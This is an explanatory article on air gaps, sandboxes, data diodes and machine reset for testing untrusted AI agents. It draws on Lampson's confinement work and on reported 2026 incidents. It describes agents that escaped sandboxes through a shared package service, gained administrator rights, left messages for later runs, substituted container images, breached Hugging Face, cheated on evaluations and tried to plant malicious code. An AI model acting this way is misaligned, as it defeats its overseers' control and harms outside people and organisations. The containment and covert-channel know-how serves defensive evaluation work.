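# Hardware isolation and machine reset for testing untrusted AI models

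## What do isolation and reset mean for a machine that runs an untrusted model?

Hardware isolation and machine reset are methods for running a program that nobody yet trusts. Isolation confines the program's effects to the machine that runs it, and reset removes those effects before the machine runs anything else. AI developers and government testers need both because they have to run a new AI model to learn what it does. They now often run it as an agent, giving it tools, such as a command line, to act over many steps.

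An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluators often switch off some of the model's safeguards to find out the most it can do. They rely instead on a sandbox, a restricted software environment meant to limit what a program can reach. Evaluators who doubt that the sandbox will contain the model use physical measures, such as unplugging the network or reinstalling the machine from a protected disc.

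### One evaluation from start to finish

In some tests, an agent has to find a protected piece of data on a small simulated network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds such tests with Inspect, its open-source framework. The sequence below follows *Sandboxing*, the framework's manual page on isolation.

Before the run, Inspect starts a new sandbox on the tool host, the machine that will run the model's commands and code. The sandbox is usually a container, a group of programs that the operating system gives its own view of files, processes and network. Inspect copies the task's files into the container and runs a set-up script. It then sends the task description to the model server, the machine that holds the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and computes its output. The model server usually has many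 accelerator chips.

That output may include a request to list the files in a directory. Nothing happens on the tool host until Inspect reads the request and passes the command into the container. Inspect then collects the result and sends it to the model server as new input. By default, it accepts at most 10 megabytes of output from a command, and the built-in sandboxes cut the beginning off anything longer. The model computes its next request, and the loop continues until the agent answers or the run reaches a limit. Each test case gets its own sandbox, and when the task is over, Inspect deletes the task's containers, images and networks.

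Other frameworks are built the same way. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, a guide for developers, separates the "harness", which manages the loop and the calls to the model, from the computer where the commands run. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Orchestration* describes a separate container for every test problem. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, AISI counts the harness's position outside the sandbox as a security advantage, because everything inside the sandbox starts with a command from Inspect. But results have to leave the sandbox, and AISI is considering whether an agent might one day use them to attack Inspect's own code.

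### The two guarantees

An isolation guarantee means that nothing leaves the machine except through channels the operator has permitted. In the example, the permitted channel is the return of command results to the harness. A reset guarantee is a justified claim that nothing a program did on a machine can affect the next program run there. Deleting a container doesn't justify that claim by itself, because the operator also needs a reason to believe that the deletion undid every change the program made.

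Isolation and reset can fail independently. Suppose an evaluator gives the same puzzle to one agent on Monday and another on Tuesday. Machine A has an air gap, meaning it has no wired or wireless network connection, but nobody wipes its disk. Monday's agent writes the solution to a file and Tuesday's agent finds it. No information has left the machine, but Tuesday's score doesn't show whether the agent could solve the puzzle itself. Machine B has an open internet connection, and the evaluator replaces the whole machine after every run. Tuesday's agent starts on a clean machine, but Monday's agent has already posted the puzzle on a public website.

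Over a series of runs, either failure can lead to the other. Tuesday's agent on machine B can download what Monday's agent posted. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a similar case from July 2026, in which agents used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left on the code-sharing site GitHub, although none had escaped its sandbox. Conversely, if the evaluator later connects machine A to a network, anything the first agent left on that machine's disk can get out. AISI's manual describes a subtler case, in which an agent with write access to a directory on the tool host rewrites the configuration file that sets the privileges of later sandboxes. Inspect blocks such access by default. Without that block, data left over from one run would weaken the isolation of the next.

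### The layers of a server

A server is a stack of layers, and a lower layer can generally read or alter the ones above it. Whether deleting a container is enough therefore depends on how far down the stack the program got.

| Layer, from the bottom up | What it does | What relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and their firmware | Compute, store and transmit; many chips run small programs of their own | Every sandbox |
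| Management controller | Lets administrators control the server from a distance | Every sandbox |
| Start-up firmware | Prepares the hardware and loads the first software from disk | Every sandbox |
| Hypervisor | Divides one machine into several virtual machines | Virtual machines and all they contain |
| Operating system | Shares out memory, files and devices; its core is the kernel | Containers |
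| Container | Gives programs a restricted view of the system | The programs inside it |
| Program | Carries out the model's commands | Nothing |

Firmware is software that is stored in a hardware component and runs before or beneath the operating system. The online guide *Platform Firmware Resiliency* notes that network cards, solid-state drives and USB devices all have their own. Firmware stays in place when the power goes off. *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), an announcement from the US standards agency NIST, says that owners may rarely or never update it during a device's lifetime.

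The management controller, often called the BMC (baseboard management controller), is a small separate computer on the server's board. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, says it works apart from the operating system, "even when the system is shut down". The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, warns that its firmware is "highly privileged", and an attacker who controls it can operate the server while bypassing ordinary security tools.

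*SideKernel* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for coding agents, sorts sandboxes into those that share the machine's kernel, those that rely on a programming language's runtime, and those that give each workload its own kernel. Containers share the machine's kernel, so a flaw in it can expose every container on the machine. AISI also advises evaluators not to rely on restricted user accounts inside a container, because a capable model may gain full administrator rights there. A virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, has its own kernel, and Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that runs each agent in a small virtual machine for this reason. To escape, a program must then break through the hypervisor, which is harder in most designs than breaking through a shared kernel, though the hypervisor still depends on the machine's firmware and chips.

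Resets also differ in which layers they reach. Reimaging means overwriting a machine's storage with a reference image, a recorded copy of its software in a state known to be good. The disc or drive that holds this copy is the reference medium. An evaluator can protect it with a write blocker, a device between the computer and the drive that allows reads but blocks writes. AISI notes that a publisher can change the image behind a familiar name, so evaluators who want the same image every time have to specify it by a digest, a fingerprint computed from its contents. Reimaging replaces what is on the disk, which normally includes the hypervisor and the operating system, but leaves most firmware unchanged. Unwanted code or data has persistence if it survives a restart or reinstallation, and firmware is one of several places where this can happen.

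### Why the model server and the tool host differ

The main task on the model server is to keep the weights from leaving the machine. Anyone who copies them has the model without the filters and monitoring that its developer puts around it. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) expected that a laboratory with a working prototype of a hypothetical human-level system would be "likely to attract espionage".

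A model server normally runs only its operator's software. The weights are data, and a command in the model's output remains text until another program acts on it. A flaw in the serving software could let the weights or output run as code. The accelerators make isolation and reset harder. Babcock and colleagues observe that graphics-chip drivers, which let an operating system control the chips, are very complicated and need low-level access to hardware. The accelerators are also expensive, so an operator cannot discard the machine on suspicion or leave it idle during a long reset.

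The tool host runs hostile code by design. It doesn't need the model's weights or, for most tasks, accelerators, so an evaluator can choose a cheap, simple machine, reimage it after every run and scrap it if anything looks wrong. This makes strict isolation and thorough reset much easier.

Evaluators sometimes give up this division of labour. Somebody who runs a small model on a workstation and lets it execute commands there has put the weights and the hostile code on the same machine. If a test requires the agent itself to train models, the tool host needs accelerators and is no longer cheap.

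### The adversary

The adversary in this setting is code written by the model. It cannot open a case, swap a chip or plug in a cable unless a person does so for it. The requirements for computing platforms under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying product security, similarly assume an attacker who cannot touch the device but has access to the software that a customer runs on it.

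This rules out attacks that need laboratory equipment. It still covers everything software can attempt from the top of the stack, including attacks on the kernel and writes to firmware where the hardware permits them. Motive makes no difference, because a program that alters a shared file by mistake spoils the next run as thoroughly as one that does so on purpose. In its account of the toolkit, AISI named accidental damage to infrastructure as its primary current concern.

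A model that cannot perform a physical action itself may persuade a person to do it. During the July 2026 tests, an agent tried to persuade real people to run malicious code. With an air-gapped tool host, an agent can reach far fewer people, and a laboratory can screen and train the few who handle the machine. But Babcock and colleagues warn that an action such as plugging something in can look harmless to a person who does not understand its significance.

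### Lampson's confinement problem

The question of isolation goes back to *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, in which the computer scientist Butler Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can use somebody else's program without letting it pass the customer's data to the program's owner. He observed that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves no evidence. In an evaluation, the customer is the evaluator, the program is whatever the model writes, and the owner can be anyone outside, including another copy of the model.

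Lampson sorted possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are places the confined program can write to and someone else can read, either at the time or later. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce; his example is the bill for the service, in which a program could encode a few bits. Covert channels pass information through something not meant for communication, such as the program's effect on system load, which another program can observe.

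A rule of "total isolation", which forbids the confined program to call any other program, would be sufficient. Lampson thought it quite impractical, because even routine requests to the operating system count as calls. He therefore allowed calls to programs that the customer trusts, and required any untrusted program it calls to be confined too. For the legitimate and covert channels he proposed "masking", in which the customer decides what goes into them and the operating system enforces the decision, slowing the program down if necessary. Where enforcement takes too many resources, the customer can limit a channel's capacity and accept some leakage.

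Lecture slides from Portland State University (2007) quote Lipner's 1975 reply to Lampson, which said that closing the covert channel seems to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". The slides attribute the problem to shared resources, which is a good argument for separate hardware. If the untrusted code has a machine to itself, no other program can observe its load, and the evaluator can concentrate on the connection that carries the results.

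The same paper discusses reset in a single paragraph. Lampson wrote that a confined program "must be memoryless", since otherwise it could collect data in one call and pass it on in another. He took this condition for granted, because a programmer can easily write a procedure that keeps nothing between calls. But security tests of whole machines between about 1969 and 1973 found that they typically did not clear a user's working memory at the end of a session, so the next user could read it. According to the National Computer Security Center's *Object Reuse Guide*, those tests led to the rule that a system must remove one user's data from storage before giving that storage to another user. The US Department of Defense later made this rule standard. The guide adds that designers commonly forgot to clear some places, such as processor registers that were new or that programmers seldom used.

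The military also had a name, *periods processing*, for using one machine at different times for material of different sensitivity and purging it in between. The term is still in NIST's glossary. Both practices aim to stop the next user from reading what the last one left. A reset for an untrusted agent must also stop any leftover code from changing what the next program does.

### What has to work

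Lampson's trusted operating system grew into the more general idea of a trusted computing base. Nibaldi (1979), in a report for the US Department of Defense, defined this as all of an operating system's access control mechanisms. NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* also includes hardware and firmware. In practice, the term covers all the parts that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. According to TechTarget's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, "trusted" means that security depends on a part, not necessarily that the part is secure.

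Each claim has its own trusted computing base. The base for the claim that a program cannot leave its container includes the kernel and everything beneath it. The base is much smaller for the claim that nothing left the air-gapped machine A. This claim holds even if the agent controls the entire operating system, provided that nobody carries anything out and no covert channel crosses the gap. The claim that nothing on machine A carried over to Tuesday is more demanding, because it depends on parts that Monday's agent may have reached, including the start-up firmware that loads the installer. Babcock and colleagues likewise noted that an air gap does nothing to protect the hardware "from modification and persistence".

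To check those parts, an evaluator must start from a root of trust, a component that the evaluator assumes is correct. Some machines can use a root of trust to produce attestation, which is signed evidence about which firmware and software they have loaded. The evaluator can't rely on that evidence if the agent can alter the root of trust.

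## Have software sandboxes held in recent evaluations?

Several software sandboxes failed in 2026. Agents at OpenAI got past the limits on their network access in May, July and September, and in July some of them broke into another company's systems. In AISI's July incident, the sandbox held, but the agents misused an internet connection that the evaluators had given them. Evaluators can end that kind of incident by withdrawing the connection. Escapes like those at OpenAI are harder to deal with because the evaluators thought they had already blocked the access that the agents used.

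In July 2026 OpenAI described a new model that could work towards a goal for a long time and often kept looking for ways to act outside its sandbox. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they reached a limit of the sandbox. AISI had introduced SandboxEscapeBench in March, which it called the first benchmark to test systematically whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. By 21 July AISI had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. Cheating doesn't require escaping the sandbox, but both begin with a search for routes that the evaluator did not intend.

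### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes the most serious of these failures. It occurred during ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find software flaws and write programs that exploit them. OpenAI ran it without the filters that normally block such work. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that the company never meant to release, and the research model did most of the damage. Each run had its own container with no direct connection to the internet. Because agents often need to install software, OpenAI let them download it through an internal package service, running Artifactory, that stood between the containers and the public software libraries.

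That service was the boundary that failed on 8 July, when agents reached the public internet through it. The next day, two agents gained full administrator rights on the virtual machine beneath their containers. They were looking for the answers to their tasks and reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have them.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets. They took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also misused accounts belonging to customers of other services. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

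OpenAI had several warnings before it understood what was happening. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through the package service, along with some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that it could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the package service down, and responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

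The alert that led OpenAI to stop the evaluation came on 19 July, almost eight weeks after agents first got out through the package service on 26 May and eleven days after they reached the internet through the rebuilt service. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to the alert on 20 July. OpenAI believes that its present monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

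The design of the test added to the strain on the sandbox. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's own evaluations. Those 198 make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents were also more likely to join these discussions when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. Evaluators looking for the upper limit of a model's ability will set very hard tasks and allow a lot of reasoning, so the most informative tests are also likely to be the hardest to contain.

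### What the fresh containers left in place

OpenAI used a new container for every run, but this did not guarantee a reset, because the package service persisted between runs and agents could write to it.

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the service asking others to upload it. The next day, agents in other runs found such notes and began adding their own. They didn't need a security flaw to do this because OpenAI had given many of its workloads the same login. In late June, agents obtained administrator rights on the service, created their own accounts, and installed plug-ins that carried out their commands. All of this remained after the runs ended, so an agent starting in a clean container could pick up the messages, passwords and tools of agents whose containers no longer existed.

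A reset therefore has to cover any state that one run can write and a later run can read, including state in shared services, whichever machine holds it. The package service was what Lampson called a storage channel, and it had a high capacity. It would have remained one even if OpenAI had replaced the tool hosts with new hardware after every run.

OpenAI reset the service once, taking the compromised copy offline on 5 July and bringing up a rebuilt one early the next day. By 8 July agents had a new message board on it, in a different form. One reason is that the rebuilt service was still shared and writable. Another may be the agents' training. OpenAI notes that the agents that started the second board had been trained while the first one existed, and it found that training had rewarded this kind of improvised communication. Training changes a model's weights, and reinstalling the tool host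 can't undo that. The problem doesn't arise when an evaluator tests a finished model with fixed weights, but OpenAI was training and testing models in the same research environment.

Two later episodes show how stored files can carry a compromise forward. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the service. They used these to make themselves administrators again, without needing a hidden program to have kept running in the meantime. On 9 July, another agent had begun trying to replace a trusted container image in the service's store with one of its own. It succeeded, although OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the substitute. Any new container started from that image would have been compromised from the start. Requesting the image by its digest, as AISI advises, should catch a substitution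 like this.

Leftover information can also reach an agent without any earlier agent's help. In April AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

In its July cleanup, OpenAI reimaged the worker machines it knew to be compromised and began to rebuild the whole cluster, including its database and storage. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by models and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages. The persistence OpenAI described relied on files, accounts, keys and plug-ins, all of which are well above the firmware level. The company later removed the package service from this environment.

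### An incident over a connection the evaluators had opened

In the evaluation that led to its incident of July 2026, AISI deliberately gave agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The evaluation compared a new simulated network with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so the 19 are not independent of one another.

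The worst of them was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, using invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and within an hour staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. That is a good response time, but detection depended on general traffic monitoring because AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation itself.

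No agent left its virtual machine, but this is weak evidence that the sandbox is strong, because AISI reports that none of them tried to. Agents did break the understanding that they would use the internet only for tools. AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. Some of the task prompts were also faulty and led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompts are only part of the explanation.

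Anthropic has also reported incidents. AISI concludes from these, OpenAI's case and its own that harm may come from capable agents that exceed their authority in a research setting, as well as from people who deliberately misuse released models.

### September, and what the testers changed

OpenAI had begun to tighten its research environment well before its next incident. On 18 August, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks. It had also begun to require stronger sandboxes for any code that a model writes, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and designed its network controls so that compromising one workload or service would not be enough to reach the internet.

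An agent at OpenAI nevertheless escaped its sandbox on 20 September. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) reports that OpenAI caught it communicating with a remote chatbot and announced a pause in reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for its latest internal model. As before, the restriction that failed was on network traffic, and the agent had obtained the access for itself. The escape came after the August measures and so is evidence against them, but it is not decisive, because OpenAI was still moving workloads to the new environment in August and some may not have had full protection a month later.

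A week after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of this type. The larger change came on 23 October, when the company cut its frontier models off from the internet during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reported that the models now work with a stored version of the web. An agent can practise looking things up in the stored copy without its requests reaching the internet. But the copy can't respond to the agent's actions as a live site would, so isolation makes training less realistic.

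OpenAI also used its strongest models to attack its own containment (red-teaming). *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet, and communicated between tasks that were meant to be isolated. OpenAI strengthened the defences and resumed frontier training. Because these were internal tests, the company could fix the weaknesses before anyone outside was harmed.

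By November, OpenAI was relying on fast response as well as isolation. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes two of the measures in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and for research workloads OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is much shorter than the 13 hours the July agents needed at Hugging Face, but it helps only after a person or system notices the problem, which took eleven days in July.

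AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its own incident and resumed most of its evaluation work around 1 October. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes at AISI: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of evaluations, and a review of how AISI designs tests and their environments. Evaluators must now justify internet access, which had been standard in AISI's cyber tests. Governments have also started to advise other testers, for example in the Australian guide *Securing AI testing environments*.

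### Bad configuration or a limit of sandboxing?

The right remedy depends on why these sandboxes failed. If people set them up badly, evaluators should set them up properly and keep using them. If a capable agent can get out of any sandbox complex enough to be useful, evaluators should run dangerous tests on machines with no connection at all.

The record contains many examples of bad configuration. At OpenAI, many workloads shared one login to a service that could reach the outside, and staff let a suspicious run continue. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, criticizes the company's response, writing that when the package service crashed in July, OpenAI rebuilt it without patching a flaw in its Linux kernel that had been public for weeks. By 19 July agents had administrator rights on a research cluster. OpenAI's report confirms that agents used a recently published kernel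 flaw that day to get out of a container. An operator can fix such a flaw by installing updates promptly, without buying new hardware.

Green, however, sees the problem as wider than one company's carelessness. He points to similar incidents at Anthropic and Google, and to outside investigators who keep finding more traces of agents on public websites. He suggests that the known cases may be "just the tip of the iceberg". If he is right, a count of published incidents understates how often containment fails. It would also be a poor guide to which laboratories have the best sandboxes, because those that look hardest for failures will report the most.

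Configuration errors also don't explain everything that happened. The maker of the package service didn't know about several of its flaws until OpenAI reported them, so no administrator could have patched them in time. A better design would still have limited the damage, for example by giving each run its own package store. But OpenAI's red-team agents later escaped from virtual machines that the company had deliberately hardened. OpenAI concluded that evaluators should never assume any single control is fully robust. According to its report, gaps often come from several unrelated changes made over days or weeks, and a group of agents may find the one mistake in an otherwise perfect configuration. On this view, large systems normally contain misconfigurations, and an agent that searches for long enough will use one to escape.

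OpenAI found that denying agents a direct connection "proved insufficient" when they could reach other systems that had one. An air gap removes all of these indirect paths by physically disconnecting the systems, and an inspector can check it without understanding the software. The gap has to enclose everything the agents can reach, so a tool host that still fetched packages from a connected service would not be air-gapped.

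A research cluster is hard to isolate because it normally depends on outside connections. It sends logs and performance measurements to people elsewhere, and it often checks identities against a central service. The new monitoring adds to this dependence, since alerts that page security staff at any hour have to leave the test environment. OpenAI's August plan therefore limited outbound access to a small set of approved destinations and placed separate controls on the sandbox and the surrounding network. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still described sandboxed environments as the company's means of containment during research. But according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company accepted that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, and it now monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

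Both explanations seem partly right. Better administration would probably have prevented the July intrusion or cut it short, since OpenAI had at least three chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. But the red-team results suggest that good administration probably won't be enough for the next models. These results don't show that every evaluation needs an air gap, because a small test on a separate tool host needs far fewer connections than a cluster that trains frontier models.

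### What an air gap or a hardware reset would have changed

In the table below, an air gap encloses the tool hosts and every service that the agents can reach. A hardware reset completely restores each tool host between runs, including its firmware, but does not reset other machines. The answers are judgments based on the published accounts. The OpenAI runs of May have a separate row because some workloads had permission to use the web through a controlled cache, while others found a way out through the package service.

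| Incident | Internet access | Would an air gap have prevented it? | Would a hardware reset have mattered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training runs, May | Granted to some agents, obtained by others | Yes for the outside activity; no for the messages between agents | Hardly, because the messages were in the shared package service |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Obtained | Yes for the intrusion; no for the takeover of the package service | Only for the worker machines that agents had compromised; the service and the model's training also carried things over |
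| AISI, 25–28 July | Granted | Yes, but the agents would have lost the live internet that the test was meant to include | No; the accounts and files that later agents reused were on GitHub |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Obtained | Yes | No sign that it would |

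## What does an air gap stop, and what has crossed one?

An air gap stops any attack that needs a network connection. People can still carry data across by hand, and nearly every publicly known breach of an air gap has depended on somebody doing so. The CISA glossary's definition (2020) permits manual transfer, since it requires only that the two systems have no physical connection and no automated logical connection.

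### Three arrangements with the same name

People use "air gap" loosely. TechTarget lists total physical isolation, isolation from other systems that may sit on the same rack, and "logical" air gaps. A more useful question for an evaluator is what would have to change before the machine could connect.

A program cannot connect a machine to a network if the machine has no network hardware. The operator can remove the network card and wireless chip, or buy a board without them. Someone has to inspect the parts to confirm that no network hardware is present, and this remains true only if nobody plugs in an adapter later. The inspection has to include the management controller, which often has its own network port.

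In other machines, the hardware is present but disabled. An unplugged cable is fairly safe, because software can't plug it back in. A wireless chip needs no cable, so its safety depends on where the operator switched it off. An agent with administrator rights can reverse a setting in the operating system. A setting in the start-up firmware is harder for the agent to change, but the air gap then depends on that firmware.

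The third arrangement is a closed network, in which several machines connect to one another but have few or no outside links. The claim then covers every machine, cable, switch and permitted link, and operators often overlook one. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate advised operators of essential services to prepare to run for three months with no outside connection. According to iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*, its guidance lists shared dependencies that can undermine isolation even when an operator thinks a system is properly separated, including network switches, storage, virtual machine platforms, user account directories and the service that sets the clocks. The package service at OpenAI was a dependency of this kind. A planned disconnection is a good way to find such dependencies, because whatever stops working was relying on the outside.

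### Moving data in and out

Even an isolated evaluation needs software, test tasks and model weights from outside, and somebody must be able to read its results. Staff can carry all of this on drives, but that is slow and they make mistakes. Nexor's *Importing Patches to a Secure Network* calls air gaps labour-intensive and prone to poor operational practice. Nexor has an interest in this claim because it sells an alternative, but the history of breaches supports it.

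The alternative is a data diode, which lets data through in only one direction. Owl Cyber Defense's *How Data Diodes Secure Critical Government Networks* gives the simplest example, a pair of serial cables with the return wire cut. Other diodes use an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other. Software cannot reverse the direction in either design because the parts needed to send data back are missing.

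But most network software relies on replies, which a diode can't carry, so Owl puts a proxy computer on each side. The sending proxy communicates with the source in both directions as usual, then converts the data into a one-way stream. The sender gets no confirmation that the data arrived.

Suppose an evaluator wants to bring 200 software packages into a closed network through a diode that points inward:

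1. On a connected machine, the evaluator downloads the packages and compares their digests with the published ones.
2. The sending proxy transmits the files, along with a list of the digests.
3. A machine inside recomputes the digests and displays any that don't match.
4. The evaluator reads that display and sends the damaged files again.

Hostile code inside the network can't send anything out through this link, whatever privileges it gains. Nothing inside the network can use the link to request another package either, so an evaluator who forgets one may have to repeat the run.

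The contents of an inward transfer still matter. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), a guide to controlled links between separated networks, treats malicious content entering the protected side as one of the main threats. This threat is less serious for an evaluator, since the tool host runs hostile code anyway. But a package could spoil the test if it contained the answer to a task or a message from an earlier agent.

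Results need a path out. A diode that points outward prevents anyone outside from sending the agent instructions, but it passes on whatever the inside machine transmits, much of which the agent wrote. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a diode with no other checks is not enough. It also notes that there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data in complex files, so a controlled link can reduce the capacity of a hidden channel but is unlikely to eliminate it.

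The best protection is therefore to send very little. Pass-or-fail results for 100 tasks take 100 bits, while a ten-megabyte transcript takes 80 million, most of which the agent may have influenced. Evaluators can read the transcripts inside the gap and export only the scores, or limit the operator's channel to plain text at a low speed. GCSB's *Diodes* (2025), a section of the New Zealand government's security manual, also recommends monitoring the volume of data that crosses, since a sudden change may indicate malicious activity.

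The same manual points out that one-way links force incoming and outgoing data onto separate paths, which makes it much harder to use one path both to attack a network and to take data out. This helps less if something outside responds automatically. For example, if an agent can output a list of packages it wants, and a script outside fetches them and sends them in, the two links together form a slow internet connection. A person who reviews each request would prevent this, but only if they actually check what is being requested.

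### What has crossed real air gaps

The best-known breach of an air gap is Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that entered Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz on a USB device and destroyed centrifuges there. Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems* repeats the common belief that US and Israeli teams led the operation. According to The Cipher Brief, it is unclear whether the person who brought in the drive knew what it carried.

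A worm called Agent.btz had reached a classified US military network two years earlier. In another article, The Cipher Brief cites reports that a foreign intelligence agency supplied infected drives to shops near NATO's headquarters in Kabul, and that someone then plugged one into a computer connected to US Central Command.

The security company ESET (2021) compared every publicly known malware framework (a set of malicious programs that work together) built for air-gapped networks. It counted 17 over about 15 years, all of which used USB drives to carry data across the gap. All 17 attacked Windows systems for espionage, and at least one was also used for sabotage. About half could only bring data out, while the rest could also take commands in.

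ESET attributed all 17 frameworks to advanced persistent threats, its term for skilled and well-resourced groups that states usually sponsor or run. Cybersecurity Help's *17 malicious frameworks target air-gapped networks for espionage* names DarkHotel, Sednit and Tropic Trooper among them. Some other attributions are disputed, and ESET knew three of the frameworks only from leaked documents.

People carried the drives, usually without knowing what was on them. In most of the frameworks, malware on an internet-connected computer infected a drive when somebody inserted it. The victim's own staff then moved the drive back and forth across the air gap, so the attackers could stay far away. In rarer cases, no connected computer was involved, and the evidence pointed to an operator or collaborator on site.

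Later attacks also used removable media. ESET found that a group called GoldenJackal had used tools for air-gapped systems against a South Asian embassy in Belarus from August 2019, and a new set of tools against a government organisation in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024. Both attacks used USB drives. ESET could not link the group to a particular state. IBM's *Hive0154, aka Mustang Panda, drops updated Toneshell backdoor* describes a USB worm that ran only on computers in Thailand, and IBM suspects that the attackers wanted to reach isolated government systems. Park (2026), in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, reports a campaign discovered in December 2025 in which a North Korea-backed group used removable media to carry commands to isolated computers and bring data out.

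This is strong evidence that defenders should first deal with removable media and the people who handle them. But it includes only the attacks that somebody found, so others may have crossed by different routes. ESET notes that its products don't send their usual reports from isolated machines, and several of the frameworks were active for years before anyone exposed them. An infected drive also leaves evidence that a radio signal would not. Some attacks arrive inside the equipment. *Talking to the Airgap* (2025), a paper on radio signals, lists hardware with hidden malicious functions and compromised suppliers alongside portable media as ways that capable attackers get in.

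An evaluation also starts from the reverse of the position the spies faced. Their hard part was getting code into a trusted network, whereas an evaluator puts the hostile code there deliberately. The agent lacks the infected outside computer that the spies used to read the drive when it came back. If staff carry results from the tool host to an ordinary office computer on a USB stick, and a flaw lets one of the files run code, the agent then has an infected computer outside.

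In a statement on its review, ESET (2021) recommended removing or disabling USB ports, cleaning drives before anyone inserts them, and preventing programs from running directly from them. Those measures mainly protect the isolated side, but an evaluator needs them at least as much on the computer that receives the results. It also helps to use separate drives for each direction, write-protect those that go in, and never return an outgoing drive to general use.

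### Sound, light, heat and radio

Researchers have spent more than 25 years looking for ways to get data out of an isolated computer without a drive or a cable. Software can change how much power a computer draws, how fast its fans turn or when its lights blink, and a suitable receiver can pick up the changes. The table gives rates measured in laboratories, most of them from a comparison in *LED-it-GO* (2017), a paper on hard-drive lights. The power-line figure comes from *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023), and the most recent result comes from *SPECTER* (2026), which uses the power supplied to USB devices.

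| Medium | Measured rate | Where the receiver has to be | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio emissions | 1 to 4,800 bits per second | Within about 5 to 10 metres | *LED-it-GO* |
| Sound | Mostly under 100 bits per second | Within about 15 metres | *LED-it-GO* |
| Heat | 1 to 8 bits per hour | Within 40 centimetres | *LED-it-GO* |
| Light | 15 to 4,000 bits per second | In line of sight | *LED-it-GO* |
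| Power line | 10 bits per second | On the building's wiring | Park and colleagues |
| USB power | 0.2 to 1 bit per second | Attached to the computer | *SPECTER* |

These rates are high enough to leak a password or an encryption key. A 256-bit key would take about a twentieth of a second at 4,800 bits per second, and 32 hours at 8 bits per hour. The rates are far too low to send the weights of a large model. One terabyte of weights would take about 53 years at 4,800 bits per second. Even a channel a thousand times faster would need 19 days of uninterrupted transmission.

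Park and colleagues point out that the experiments assume malware already on the isolated computer, a receiver within range and no interference. They expect much lower performance in practice, because an attacker also has to avoid being noticed. Some channels are easy to notice, such as the USB method, which can trigger notifications on the computer or make a connected phone show that it is charging and then not charging.

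Almost all of this research concerns data leaving an air-gapped machine, but *Talking to the Airgap* shows that some small embedded devices can receive radio commands even though they have no radio. This attack also requires the attacker's code to be running on the device already.

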